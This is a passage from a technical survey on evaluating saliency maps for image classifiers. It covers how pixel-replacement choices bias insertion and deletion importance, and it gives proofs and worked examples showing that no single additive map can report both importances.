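Accuracy with only the context differs by up to 22 percentage points across the last four rows, far more than the average gaps for networks with 1,000 classes in the previous section.

Blur leaves coarse shapes and colours behind. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred entire pictures, the average score for the correct class was still 0.32, so v(∅) can be high, which limits how large insertion importance can be. Noise gave the lowest accuracy, but it may also have stopped the network from using the background, which contains real evidence about the bird. The low accuracy therefore doesn't prove that noise removed the bird best.

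Replacing removed pixels with grey can add evidence for other classes. LIME greys out random segments of a picture, and in 100,000 such pictures, about 20% of the network's answers were "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom. A piece of another photograph looks more natural, but it also adds evidence for whatever that photograph shows. Blücher and colleagues found that this replacement made confidence fall steeply.

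These side effects can even change the sign of an importance. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a photograph of a freight car scored 0.832. Greying out background around the car reduced the score to 0.003, giving that background a deletion importance of 0.829. With generated background in the same place, the score was 0.898, so the deletion importance was −0.066. The grey version suggests that the network can hardly recognise the car without its context. The generated version suggests that the network doesn't need the original context, but it doesn't show that context is unimportant, because the generated background may contain much the same evidence as the original.

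The outline of the removed region can also reveal what was there. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only masks derived from saliency maps, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full pictures. This shows how much information the masks contain, but not how much of it an ordinary classifier uses, because this network was trained on the masks.

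If a classifier uses the outline of the removed region, the gap between deletion and insertion importance shrinks. Suppose a grey bear-shaped hole raises the score of the snow alone from 0.20 to 0.30. The snow's insertion importance then rises from 0.10 to 0.20 while its deletion importance stays at 0.30, so the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

Vision transformers turn each patch of a picture into a token, a list of numbers, so we can remove patches by dropping their tokens and leave the hole unfilled. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers still classify a picture correctly after this, while ResNet-50 gives plausible but wrong answers for the masked version. The paper says that dropping tokens avoids missingness bias. That seems too strong, since the remaining tokens still carry their positions, which reveal the shape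 of the hole, and a network trained on complete pictures may handle only a few tokens badly.

Tokens are also coarse. In Qwen2-VL, a model that takes both images and text, *SpurLens* (2025) drops them in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, so removing an object also removes some of the context around it.

### Generated content measures something different

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that blur, noise and average colours test a classifier on pictures unlike those it learned from. They instead average the score over content that could plausibly have been in the missing region:

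$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{x} \sim p(\hat{x} \mid x_S)}\big[f(x_S, \hat{x})\big]$$

Here x_S is the visible part of the picture, x̂ is a possible filling for the rest, and f is the classifier's score. A generative network supplies the fillings.

The quality of these fillings depends on the direction of the test. Agarwal and Nguyen used the same in-filling network as Chang and colleagues on 50 bird pictures. The network produced realistic scenes when it replaced the bird, but when it filled in the background around the bird, it added feathers and beaks, because it had learned to fill holes in scenes rather than build scenes around objects. For v(∅), it has no visible pixels to guide it.

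The two groups also prefer opposite searches. Chang and colleagues found more artefacts when searching for the smallest region to delete than for the smallest sufficient region, especially with an average-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because a mask can succeed by raising the score of any of the other 999 classes. Agarwal and Nguyen chose deletion because it suits the in-filling network, and their maps located objects better, with an error of 24.0% against 27.9%. But they also changed the search procedure, so the choice of deletion may not explain the whole improvement.

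Picard and colleagues raise a more basic objection. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a generator that fills in the removed snow will probably produce more snow. Removing the pixels the classifier relies on then has no effect on its output.

The replacement changes the gap for the earlier classifier that responds only to snow, scoring 0.90 with snow and 0.10 without. With a grey fill, the gap is zero. Now suppose we instead use a generator that always paints snow around a polar bear. Deleting the snow leaves the score at 0.90, so the snow's deletion importance is zero. If the empty picture still scores 0.10, the snow's insertion importance is 0.80 and the gap is −0.80.

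This redundancy comes from the generator. Polar bears usually stand on snow, so the bear is evidence of snow in the missing region, even though the classifier doesn't use the bear. Blücher and colleagues distinguish in general between replacements that depend on the visible pixels and those that don't. The first kind is reasonable for estimating what the classifier would probably output without a region. The second kind is needed to test whether the classifier itself combines two regions.

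### How the replacement favours particular saliency methods

Picard and colleagues ranked more than 15 saliency methods by their deletion curves and found that the ranking changed with what replaced the removed pixels. To check whether deep networks caused this, they analysed a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results.

Setting pixel i to zero lowers this linear model's score by x_i w_i. The best deletion order therefore starts with the largest x_i w_i, which is how Gradient-Input, Integrated Gradients, Occlusion and RISE rank the pixels. If we instead add random noise between 0 and 1 to the pixel, the score changes by w_i/2 on average. This average doesn't depend on the pixel's value, so the relevant order is that of the weights, which Saliency (the plain gradient) and SmoothGrad use.

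Two pixels are enough to show the difference. Pixel A has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 1, and pixel B has a value of 0.2 and a weight of 3:

| What we do to the pixel | Average change in score, A | Average change in score, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| set it to zero | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| add noise to it | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| replace it with noise | −0.4 | +0.9 |

A matters more in the first row and B in the other two. In the last row, they even have opposite signs.

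The paper concludes that Saliency and SmoothGrad minimise the deletion area when noise is added, but the sign appears to be wrong. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the score wherever the weight is positive, so starting with the largest weights gives the largest area. The stated result would hold for noise that is negative on average. The main point still holds, because the best order depends on w_i when noise is added and on x_i w_i in the other case.

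The linear model only adds up pixel contributions, so the gap between the two importances stays at zero under any replacement that doesn't depend on the visible pixels, even though both importances change. The importances can therefore change with the replacement while the gap stays the same, though this isn't guaranteed for deep networks.

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove information about the class while keeping the picture close to the training data. They tested 11 replacements, including plain colours, noise, shuffled pixels and scrambled frequencies. None did both, and those that removed more information generally produced pictures less like the training data.

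To fix this, they compute a replacement image for each network. They give the image the dataset's average strength at each frequency, then adjust the phases of the frequencies until the features entering the network's final layer are as close to zero as possible. The network's output then depends almost entirely on the final layer's bias terms, which favor some classes regardless of the input. This gave a better trade-off than the 11 standard replacements.

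Such an image is a sensible choice for v(∅), which should contain as little evidence as possible. It is less clearly suited to partly masked pictures. Placing a piece of it next to a bear may change the network's features, because they depend on the whole picture.

### Why removing the most and least important pixels first gives different rankings

Removing a map's least important pixels first produces an insertion curve in reverse, so comparing this order with removing the most important pixels first also compares insertion with deletion. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods on CIFAR-10 using each order. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour, the two rankings had a correlation of about zero.

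They then tried a replacement that makes the mask harder to detect. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for the four nearest and 1/12 for the diagonal ones, and adds a little noise. Where neighbours are missing too, it solves for all the missing pixels together. The correlation rose to 0.58. It rose just as much, from −0.01 to 0.61, when they trained new classifiers on the masked pictures. Because these classifiers had seen masked pictures in training, unfamiliarity can't easily explain the original disagreement. This supports the idea that the mask's outline was leaking information.

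Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, trained a classifier once, with randomly blacked-out pixels and squares in some of the training pictures. On Food101, a set of food photographs, its score fell more slowly than an ordinary network's when they removed the most important pixels first. When they started with pixels that a map marked as evidence against the class, its score rose at first, as it should, while the ordinary network's fell immediately. Some of the ordinary network's drop was therefore probably an artefact. But the new network is a different classifier, with an accuracy of 81.5% instead of 83.5%, so its gap may differ from the original's.

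Blücher and colleagues tried 40 combinations of replacement, segment size and network on 100 ImageNet pictures. These combinations produced 17 different rankings of the saliency methods when the most important pixels were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first. The choice of replacement affected the network's confidence in masked pictures more than the number or shape of the segments did.

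They attribute part of the inconsistency to how far a good map's score can differ from that of a random order in each test. Suppose a replacement ruins predictions so quickly that removing pixels in random order gives an area under the curve of 0.20. Removing the most important pixels first can lower this area by at most 0.20, while removing the least important first can raise it by up to 0.80. A replacement that harms predictions more slowly increases the possible difference in the first test and reduces it in the second.

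Blücher and colleagues therefore subtracted one area from the other, which cancelled the random result and reduced the number of rankings to seven. But when Picard and colleagues tried this combined score with 10 replacements, many of which removed more information, the rankings were unstable again. A score that merges the two directions also can't show how much they differ.

Picard and colleagues also found that, for a ResNet50, changing the replacement altered insertion rankings much less than deletion rankings. They don't regard this as a strength. Insertion starts with such an unfamiliar picture that it may mainly give high scores to maps that quickly make the picture look normal again.

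Even a classifier trained on masked pictures can give different results for the two orders. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) point out that a map can give negative importance to parts of an object because they are even better evidence for another class. If we remove the highest-ranked pixels and retrain, these parts remain, and the new classifier can learn to use them. Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the highest-ranked pixels instead. They also argue that the test should use the same replacement as the map, because a map that measures importance relative to black doesn't predict the effect of blurring pixels.

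### Removing a region from two frames or from the whole clip

What is removed can matter as much as what replaces it. Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, studied networks that estimate the ejection fraction from ultrasound videos of the heart. The ejection fraction is the share of blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Blacking out the ventricle could itself affect the estimate, so they filled it with pixels drawn at random from elsewhere in the scan. They also replaced a control region of the same area and compared the effects.

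Experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames in each clip. For one network, VideoMAE, the results depended on whether Han and Kim changed just those two frames or all of them:

| Frames changed | Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control region | Clips in which neither the ventricle nor the region marked by the saliency map mattered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| two | 0.95 times | 95% |
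| all 32 | 2.0 times | 62% |

The first row suggests that the network doesn't use the ventricle, and the second suggests that it does. Both tests use deletion and the same kind of replacement, but when only two frames are changed, the other 30 still show the ventricle. Similarly, removing one seal's face has little effect when other seals remain visible. Testing a larger group revealed this, which trying more replacements wouldn't have done.

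Han and Kim also repeated the whole-clip measurement with new random pixels and control regions, and found a reliability of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 would mean no measurement noise. This rules out an unlucky draw as the explanation, but not a bias shared by all random fills of this kind.

### Checking whether the gap keeps its sign

A practical way to separate artefacts from interactions is to measure both importances under several replacements that are likely to fail in different ways. Grey creates edges, blur leaves evidence behind, and pieces of unrelated photographs add evidence for other classes. Each replacement needs its own v(∅), v(S) and v(N∖S), averaged over several draws if the replacement is random, but v(N) is the same for all of them.

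The polar bear picture might give these (invented) results:

| Replacement | Nothing | Snow | Bear | Both | Snow inserted | Snow removed | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| grey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| blur | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.15 | +0.07 |
| unrelated photographs | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.55 | +0.47 |

The gap is positive in every row, so synergy is a more credible explanation than an artifact of using grey as the replacement. But the gap's size varies almost sevenfold, so reporting +0.20 as a property of the classifier would be misleading. If the sign had changed between rows, we couldn't call the result synergy or redundancy without saying which replacement we used.

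Replacing the removed pixels with generated content is also worth testing, but the results are best reported in a separate table, because generated content can create redundancy between the regions even when the classifier uses only one of them.

Agreement between replacements isn't proof, because they may share an artefact. All three can reveal the outline, for example, and all three might do most of their damage with the first few patches. A control region like Han and Kim's can help with the second problem. The control is a region of the same size and shape that should have little to do with the class, such as a patch of plain sky. If the penalty for masking depends only on the masked area, it is the same for both regions, and subtracting the control's gap removes it. This works for a small group of pixels, but a picture rarely has an irrelevant region large enough to be a control for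 the whole context.

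## Why one saliency map cannot report both numbers

A saliency map gives each patch one number, and people usually read it as how much the patch matters, without asking whether that means inserting the patch or removing it. The argument against this reading has three premises:

1. The map gives a group of pixels one number. In an additive map, it is the sum of the pixels' numbers.
2. People read this number both as the group's insertion importance and as its deletion importance.
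3. The group's insertion–deletion gap is not zero.

One number can't equal two different numbers, so the reading is wrong in at least one direction. We can also work out by how much. Let A be the map's number for the group, I its insertion importance and D its deletion importance. Going from I to D by way of A can't be shorter than going directly:

$$|A - I| + |D - A| \ge |D - I|$$

The right-hand side is the gap between the group's importance by removal and its importance by insertion. If both errors on the left were smaller than half the gap, their sum would be smaller than the gap, which contradicts the inequality. The map's number therefore differs from at least one of the two importances by at least half the gap.

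The snow in the polar bear picture has an insertion importance of 0.10 and a deletion importance of 0.30. The best single number for both is 0.20, which differs from each by 0.10. In the picture where either of two patches is enough, each patch has an insertion importance of 1 and a deletion importance of 0, so any single number differs from one of them by at least 0.5.

The proof applies however a method computes its map, so it covers gradients, Grad-CAM and Shapley values. It assumes that the number is read directly as the importance, without decoding. Someone could otherwise combine 0.10 and 0.30 into 0.1030 and separate them later, but that would still be two numbers.

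### Adding up patches can make the error larger

The smallest possible error for one group on its own is half the gap. An additive map may not achieve this minimum for every group at once, because its numbers for single patches determine its numbers for all larger groups.

Suppose a classifier scores 1 if it sees all three patches of a picture and 0 otherwise. Every group of one or two patches has an insertion importance of 0 and a deletion importance of 1, so giving each of these groups a value of 0.5 would limit the error to 0.5. But an additive map gives a group the sum of its patches' values. If each patch gets 0.5, each pair gets 1, which differs from the pair's insertion importance by 1. The best additive map gives each patch 1/3, and its error is 2/3 for both the deletion importance of a single patch and the insertion importance of a pair. If the classifier instead needs all of d patches,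 the largest error of the best additive map is 1 − 1/d, which approaches 1 as d grows.

An additive map can fail even if all the gaps are zero. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of the three patches are visible, and 0 otherwise. Inserting one patch alone or removing one from the full image doesn't change the score, so each patch has an importance of 0 in both directions. Each pair has an importance of 1 in both directions. Insertion and deletion agree about every group, but an additive map that assigns 0 to each patch must also assign 0 to each pair.

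For games in which each group either wins or loses, *The topology of simple games* (2025) gives the general condition under which insertion and deletion agree about every group. They agree exactly when, however the players are split in two, one side wins and the other loses. Majority voting with an odd number of voters meets this condition, even though it isn't additive.

An additive map can match the insertion importance of every group only if the classifier itself adds up separate contributions. The same condition applies to matching the deletion importance of every group. When the classifier meets this condition, the gap between the two importances is zero for every group, so a map that matches one also matches the other.

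*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* describes a related test called Sensitivity-n. A map passes if, for any n features, the sum of their numbers equals the change in the output when we remove those features. No method passes exactly for every n, so researchers instead measure the correlation between the sums and the changes over random groups. A high correlation is much easier to achieve than exact equality because, for example, doubling every number in a map doesn't change the correlation.

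### A ranking can fail too

One objection is that people only use maps to rank pixels, so the amounts don't matter. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) treats its own maps this way. Their order is meaningful, but their values don't show how far the classifier's output would fall. The half-gap bound is about amounts, so it doesn't apply to a ranking.

However, a ranking can fail for a similar reason. Suppose a picture has three patches, where a and b each show a seal and c shows the ice around them. The score is 0.6 if at least one of a and b is visible, plus 0.4 if c is visible.

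| Group | Insertion importance | Deletion importance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 0.6 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| a and b | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| a and c | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| b and c | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The best patch to insert first is either seal, a or b. The next should be c, because the other seal adds nothing. The best patch to delete first is c, because removing just one seal has no effect. A single ranking therefore cannot start with the best patch for both insertion and deletion.

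Even for deletion alone, no ranking is best at every step. The best single patch to remove is c, but the best pair is a and b, so a ranking that puts c first cannot have the best pair as its top two.

An additive map also cannot rank the groups correctly by deletion importance. Removing c lowers the score more than removing b, so c must have a higher number than b. Adding a's number to both then ranks the pair a and c above the pair a and b, even though removing a and b lowers the score more than removing a and c.

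The areas under the curves for the three-patch picture are:

| Order | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a, c, b | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| c, a, b | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| a, b, c | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Swapping a and b changes nothing, so these rows cover all six orders. The best order for insertion is the worst for deletion. There is always an order with the smallest deletion area, here c, a, b, but it isn't the best order at every step.

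Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022), in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance*, list four common importance scores. They disagree about the three patches:

| Importance score | a | b | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| value alone (insertion) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| ablation (deletion) | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| largest gain in any context | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

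Møller and colleagues note that a ranking works at every size only if the best set of n features is part of the best set of n + 1. They prove that if this condition holds, the order with the largest insertion area gives the best set of every size. They point out that anyone who shows a single graded map implicitly assumes the condition, although it is arguably unrealistic for many models. Without it, each size would need its own map.

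Møller and colleagues say that their results carry over to deletion, but their deletion formula removes the lowest-ranked features first, whereas RISE removes the highest-ranked first. Their formula therefore only reverses the insertion curve. One ranking is best at every step of both RISE curves only if, for every n, its top n features are both the best n to insert and the best n to remove.

### How interactions affect the two areas

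Hama and colleagues split the score into one term for every subset of features and use these terms to show how interactions change the area under each curve. In the three-patch picture, the terms are 0.6 for a, 0.6 for b, 0.4 for c and −0.6 for a and b together. The negative term cancels the 0.6 that the second seal would otherwise add.

If we measure the area by adding up the scores at every step, including the start and the end, their result gives

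$$\text{insertion: } \sum_u (n - \text{last}(u) + 1)\,\Delta_u \qquad \text{deletion: } \sum_u \text{first}(u)\,\Delta_u$$

Δ_u is the term for the subset u, and first(u) and last(u) are the ranking positions of its earliest and latest members. The formulas leave out the score of the blank picture, which is zero here. A term starts to count during insertion when the last member of its subset is added, and stops counting during deletion when the first member is removed.

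For the order a, c, b, the insertion formula gives 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.6 = 2.6. The scores along the curve are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1, which also add up to 2.6.

A single patch has only one position in an order, so insertion and deletion both favour putting large single-patch terms early. Only interactions between patches can make them favour different orders. If two patches work only as a pair, a good insertion order has both early, while a good deletion order needs only one early, because removing either breaks the pair. Redundancy instead favours moving one of the two patches later in an insertion order and both later in a deletion order. This is why the best insertion order has one seal last, while the best deletion order has both seals after the ice.

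Hama and colleagues also show that ranking by Shapley value doesn't always give the largest insertion area. In one version of their example, three features have terms of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have an interaction of −1.5. The Shapley value splits the interaction equally, so the features get 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Inserting them in that order gives a sum of 11, but swapping the last two gives 11.5. The Shapley order is still better for deletion, where lower is better, with a sum of 8.5 compared with 9.5 for the swapped order.

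A single ranking of patches can still be best for both insertion and deletion if each patch contributes a fixed amount of evidence and the score always rises with the total, as in logistic regression. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order then maximises the insertion area. The same order is best for deletion because removing the patches with the most evidence first leaves the least behind. This holds even when the gap in probability is far from zero. For linear models, Picard and colleagues likewise prove that the methods that are optimal for deletion are also optimal for insertion. A non-zero gap therefore doesn't always rule out a single ranking, although it does rule out a single set of amounts.

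### The Shapley value is the same in both directions

The Shapley value averages a patch's gain over all contexts, from the empty picture to the nearly full one, so it can't show whether the patch's importance came from insertion or deletion.

To see why, define a second game in which the value of each group is its deletion importance:

$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

Game theorists call this the dual game, and *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) defines it for cooperative games in general. When patch i joins a group S in the dual game, the gain is

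$$v^*(S \cup \{i\}) - v^*(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\})) = v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)$$

where T contains every patch that is neither i nor in S. So each gain in the deletion game is also a gain in the original game, but with T already in place instead of S.

If S has s members, T has n − 1 − s. There are equally many groups of these two sizes, so the Shapley value gives them the same weight. As S runs through all the groups without i, so does T. Both games therefore average the same gains with the same weights, and i gets the same Shapley value in both. (The insertion game subtracts v(∅) from every score, which doesn't affect the gains.)

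For patch a, the gains are:

| Patches already in place | Weight | Gain in the insertion game | Gain in the deletion game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b | 1/6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| c | 1/6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| b and c | 1/3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Sumiyasu and colleagues define a separate Shapley value for deletion, which measures a pixel's contribution by its absence. Its formula has the same gains and weights as the ordinary Shapley value, so the two values are equal. MoXI's insertion and deletion maps can differ only because MoXI doesn't use the full Shapley average.

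In voting theory, this symmetry is an advantage. Abe (2026), in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games*, studies the Shapley–Shubik index, which applies the Shapley value to voting. The original game describes which groups can pass a proposal, and the dual game which groups can block one. Abe calls an index self-dual if it gives each voter the same power in both games, and proves that the Shapley–Shubik index is the only index that satisfies self-duality and four other conditions.

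The symmetry hides information that is useful for studying a classifier. A game in which any one of ten patches is enough is the dual of a game in which all ten are needed, and each patch has a Shapley value of 0.1 in both. But removing one patch has no effect in the first game and ends the prediction in the second. A simple average of insertion and deletion importance has the same limitation, since swapping the two doesn't change it.

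The Shapley map can still be the best available compromise. In the three-patch picture, a's Shapley value of 0.3 is halfway between its deletion importance of 0.6 and its insertion importance of 0, and the total of 0.7 for a and c is halfway between 1.0 and 0.4. A group's Shapley total is always halfway between its two importances when interactions involve at most two patches at a time. This is because the group's deletion importance includes all of its interactions with patches outside the group, its insertion importance includes none of them, and its Shapley total includes half of each.

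### Adding up the errors over all groups

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) measures how far additive maps are from the correct importances over all groups. The total insertion error is the sum, over all groups, of the absolute difference between the group's insertion importance and the total of the numbers the map assigns to its features. The total deletion error is defined the same way for deletion importance.

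One of their examples is a score that is 1 if all d features are present and 0 otherwise. With four features there are 16 groups, and giving every feature the same number leads to these totals:

| Number for each feature | Total insertion error | Total deletion error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 15 |
| 0.25 (the Shapley value) | 7 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 5 |

The smallest possible total insertion error is 1 and the smallest possible total deletion error is 5, but no map achieves both. For each group, the two errors add up to at least the gap between the group's insertion and deletion scores. Fourteen groups have a gap of 1, so the two totals must add up to at least 14. The Shapley map's totals add up to exactly 14.

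You et al. prove that for a score of this kind with any number of features, a map of zeros has a total insertion error of at most 1. They prove a lower bound on the deletion error by treating the search for the best map as a linear programming problem. Every valid solution to a companion problem, called the dual, gives an error that no map can get below. They prove a similar bound on the insertion error for a score that adds two such products with some features in common. These theorems don't establish how quickly the bounds grow with the number of features.

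They conjecture exponential growth in both cases. They solved the problems numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitted exponential curves to the results. The relative error of the fit was 0.012 for deletion with one product but 0.188 for insertion with two products, so the evidence for exponential growth is weaker in the second case.

A short calculation confirms exponential growth for one product. The features are interchangeable, so some best map gives them all the same number. For even d, the smallest total deletion error is then

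$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

This is 5 for four features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty, and it nearly doubles with each further feature.

However, the number of groups doubles with each added feature too. With 20 features, the average error is 184,755 divided by about 1.05 million groups, or 0.18, compared with 0.31 for four features. The total grows exponentially while the average falls. This average mostly reflects groups that contain about half of the features, and the error is much worse for small groups, which people are more likely to ask about. With 20 features, a map with the smallest total deletion error gives each feature about 0.1, although removing any one of them lowers the score by 1.

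The proofs in You et al. require only scores that multiply features together, not correlation in the data, although the paper describes the problem as one of correlated features. You et al. chose these scores to be hard for additive maps, so the results don't show how often trained image classifiers behave this way. Both errors disappear if suitable groups of features get their own numbers.

### Impossibility theorems about other questions

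A better-known result sounds similar. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to changes in a feature. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its numbers add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's number depends only on its own function.

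Suppose a picture has a single pixel of brightness 0.5 and the baseline is black. Two networks both give the baseline a score of 0.2 and the picture a score of 0.5. The first network's score rises steadily with brightness, while the second's climbs to 0.8 at a brightness of 0.25 and then falls to 0.5. Completeness requires the pixel's saliency value to be 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for both networks, but making the pixel slightly brighter raises the first network's score and lowers the second's.

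The theorem generalises this example. For any behaviour near the current input and any number in the map, some model has both, as long as the class of models is rich enough and the baseline extends beyond the region near the input. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough. Someone who sees only the map can't tell such models apart. If a test based on the map detects every rising model with probability at least 80%, it must give false alarms for some falling models with probability of about 80% or more.

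This is a different claim from the half-gap bound. The example has only one pixel, so there are no interactions, and the map correctly gives its insertion and deletion importance as 0.3 each. The map lacks information about small changes to the pixel, whereas insertion and deletion replace it completely. The theorem also concerns what someone can infer without knowing the model, while the half-gap bound applies even when we know all four scores. Finally, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient is enough to answer their question if the changes are small enough, but the half-gap bound applies to the gradient too.

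They also tested trained networks, where SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing. On images, the other three methods they tried, including the gradient, also performed close to random guessing. Their image features were single pixels, so this result is little evidence about larger groups. They recommend defining the question precisely and then answering it by running the model repeatedly.

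Harel and colleagues prove two further inconsistencies. The first arises when a patch's importance is defined as its largest gain in any context. Suppose either of two patches is enough in one picture, and both are needed in another. A patch's largest gain is 1 in each picture, so the average is 1. But if we average the scores of the two pictures first, the patch always adds 0.5, so its largest gain is 0.5. Insertion and deletion importance don't have this problem, because each is a difference between two scores. Second, the properties behind SHAP conflict with the requirement that each feature always have the same importance in the model as in its data, even if the model predicts perfectly. Both inconsistencies concern the same importance score in different settings, not insertion and deletion on one picture.

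### If the gaps are small in practice

None of this matters much if the gaps are small. For someone who accepts errors of up to 0.05, the half-gap bound is an obstacle only if the gap exceeds 0.10. There is some evidence that gaps are smaller than that. For recent networks with 1,000 classes, the average gap for the whole context was between −1 and +3 percentage points, so half of it is at most 1.5 points.

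One ranking can also do fairly well on several tests. Møller and colleagues trained a network called Ra-NEM to rank pixels. Its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494 over four classifiers, compared with 0.422 for RISE. Their formula computes both areas from images that keep the highest-ranked pixels, so the score is mostly evidence about insertion. But Ra-NEM also did better on a deletion test. To change ResNet50's answer, they had to replace an average of 17% of the picture when following Ra-NEM's ranking and 24% when following RISE's. These results show that Ra-NEM's ranking is better than RISE's, but not how close it comes to the best ranking for each direction.

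The opposing evidence comes from pictures with several objects of the same class, such as the seals or strawberries that Trędowicz and colleagues used. If one object has an insertion importance of 0.8 and a deletion importance of 0, any single number differs from at least one of these values by at least 0.4. Such cases can occur even when the average gap is close to zero.

MoXI does much better than the Shapley value in the insertion test. This may be because it uses a separate ranking for each direction, but much of the difference could come from its avoiding redundant patches. To test directly whether a ranking needs to be specific to one direction, one could use MoXI's insertion order for deletion and its deletion order for insertion, then measure how much worse each one does.

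We can use Hama and colleagues' formulas as a rough check for interactions. If we insert patches in random order and average the curves, an additive classifier gives a straight line. The area under the average curve tends to be smaller than the line's when patches are synergistic and larger when they are redundant. In the three-patch picture, the average area is 0.63, compared with 0.50 for the line, because the two seals are redundant. Synergy and redundancy can cancel here too, so an area of 0.50 wouldn't rule out interactions.

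For a particular group, we can check whether one number is enough by measuring the gap between the two, but the four runs this takes already give us both numbers.

### What one map can still do

Some uses of a single map remain possible, under the following conditions:

- **One importance for each patch:** a map can show the exact insertion importance or the exact deletion importance of every patch on a grid. The caption has to name the direction, and the numbers for larger groups may not add up.
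- **Both importances for every group:** an additive map can report these exactly only if the classifier is additive on the chosen scale.
- **A compromise for every group:** a Shapley map misses both importances by exactly half the gap if interactions involve at most two patches at a time. With larger interactions, some errors may be greater.
- **One ranking for both directions:** this works at every step if the score always rises with a sum of separate contributions, as in logistic regression. It can work for other classifiers too, but only if the same patches are the best to insert and the best to remove at every size.

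## Single maps that compromise between the two directions

A single saliency map can take both directions into account if we decide how much each one counts. The simplest rule counts them equally. It looks for a region S that scores high when shown alone and leaves a low score when removed, so that v(S) − v(N∖S) is as large as possible. If I is the region's insertion importance and D its deletion importance, then

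$$v(S) - v(N \setminus S) = I + D - \big[v(N) - v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the same for every region, so the rule maximises I + D. For the bear, 0.60 − 0.20 and 0.50 + 0.70 − 0.80 both equal 0.40.

This rule does not depend on the insertion–deletion gap, D − I, so a region with an insertion importance of 0.8 and a deletion importance of 0 does as well as one with the two values swapped. Several methods for making maps use the rule in some form, and so does a common score for comparing maps.

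### One mask for both tests

I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method, originally searched only for masks that lower the network's score when the masked pixels are deleted. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that these masks tended to break the features the network relies on without covering them fully. For example, cutting a strip out of a dog's face might stop a network from recognising the dog, but the network couldn't recognise the dog from the strip alone. The problem was worse for finer-resolution masks.

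Its successor, *iGOS++* (2020), adds the insertion test. It optimises one mask for deletion and another for insertion, and links them through their product. The insertion area rose from 66% to 73% for 7 × 7 masks, and from 59% to 72% for finer ones.

The finer masks helped researchers find a fault in a network trained on more than 10,000 chest X-rays to detect COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner of the image. The researchers confirmed that the network classified some patients as having COVID-19 from the character alone. Removing such characters from the data made new classifiers generalise better.

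Weighting insertion and deletion equally can still favour the region that deletion alone would select. Suppose a picture shows two seals, and the score is 0.8 if at least one is visible and 0 otherwise. One seal has I = 0.8 and D = 0, for a sum of 0.8. Both seals together have I = D = 0.8, for a sum of 1.6. Unless the penalty for area is large, the joint search selects both seals, as deletion would. The selected region is enough for the prediction, and removing it reduces the score to 0, but the mask doesn't show that one seal would have been enough.

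The Oregon State group noticed such cases while developing I-GOS. For a photograph of a school bus, the network's confidence was high when it was given only a small patch, and also when it was given everything except that patch. The group took this as a hint that the network can reach the same answer in several ways, and that a single heat map may not be enough.

### Optimising an order of pixels

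Mask optimisation usually needs a penalty on area, whose strength affects which region it selects. Singh and Namboodiri (2024), in *Saliency as a Schedule*, avoid the penalty by optimising an order of pixels instead of one region. Their method works like this:

1. Give every pixel an adjustable number, smooth the numbers so that neighbours are similar, and sharpen the contrast.
2. Turn the result into 20 masks of increasing size, from 5% of the picture to all of it.
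3. Run the classifier on the picture with each mask applied, using blur as the replacement.
4. Adjust the numbers to improve the scores, and repeat.

If m̃ is the smoothed map, mask k is

$$m_k = \sigma(\tilde{m} - t_k)$$

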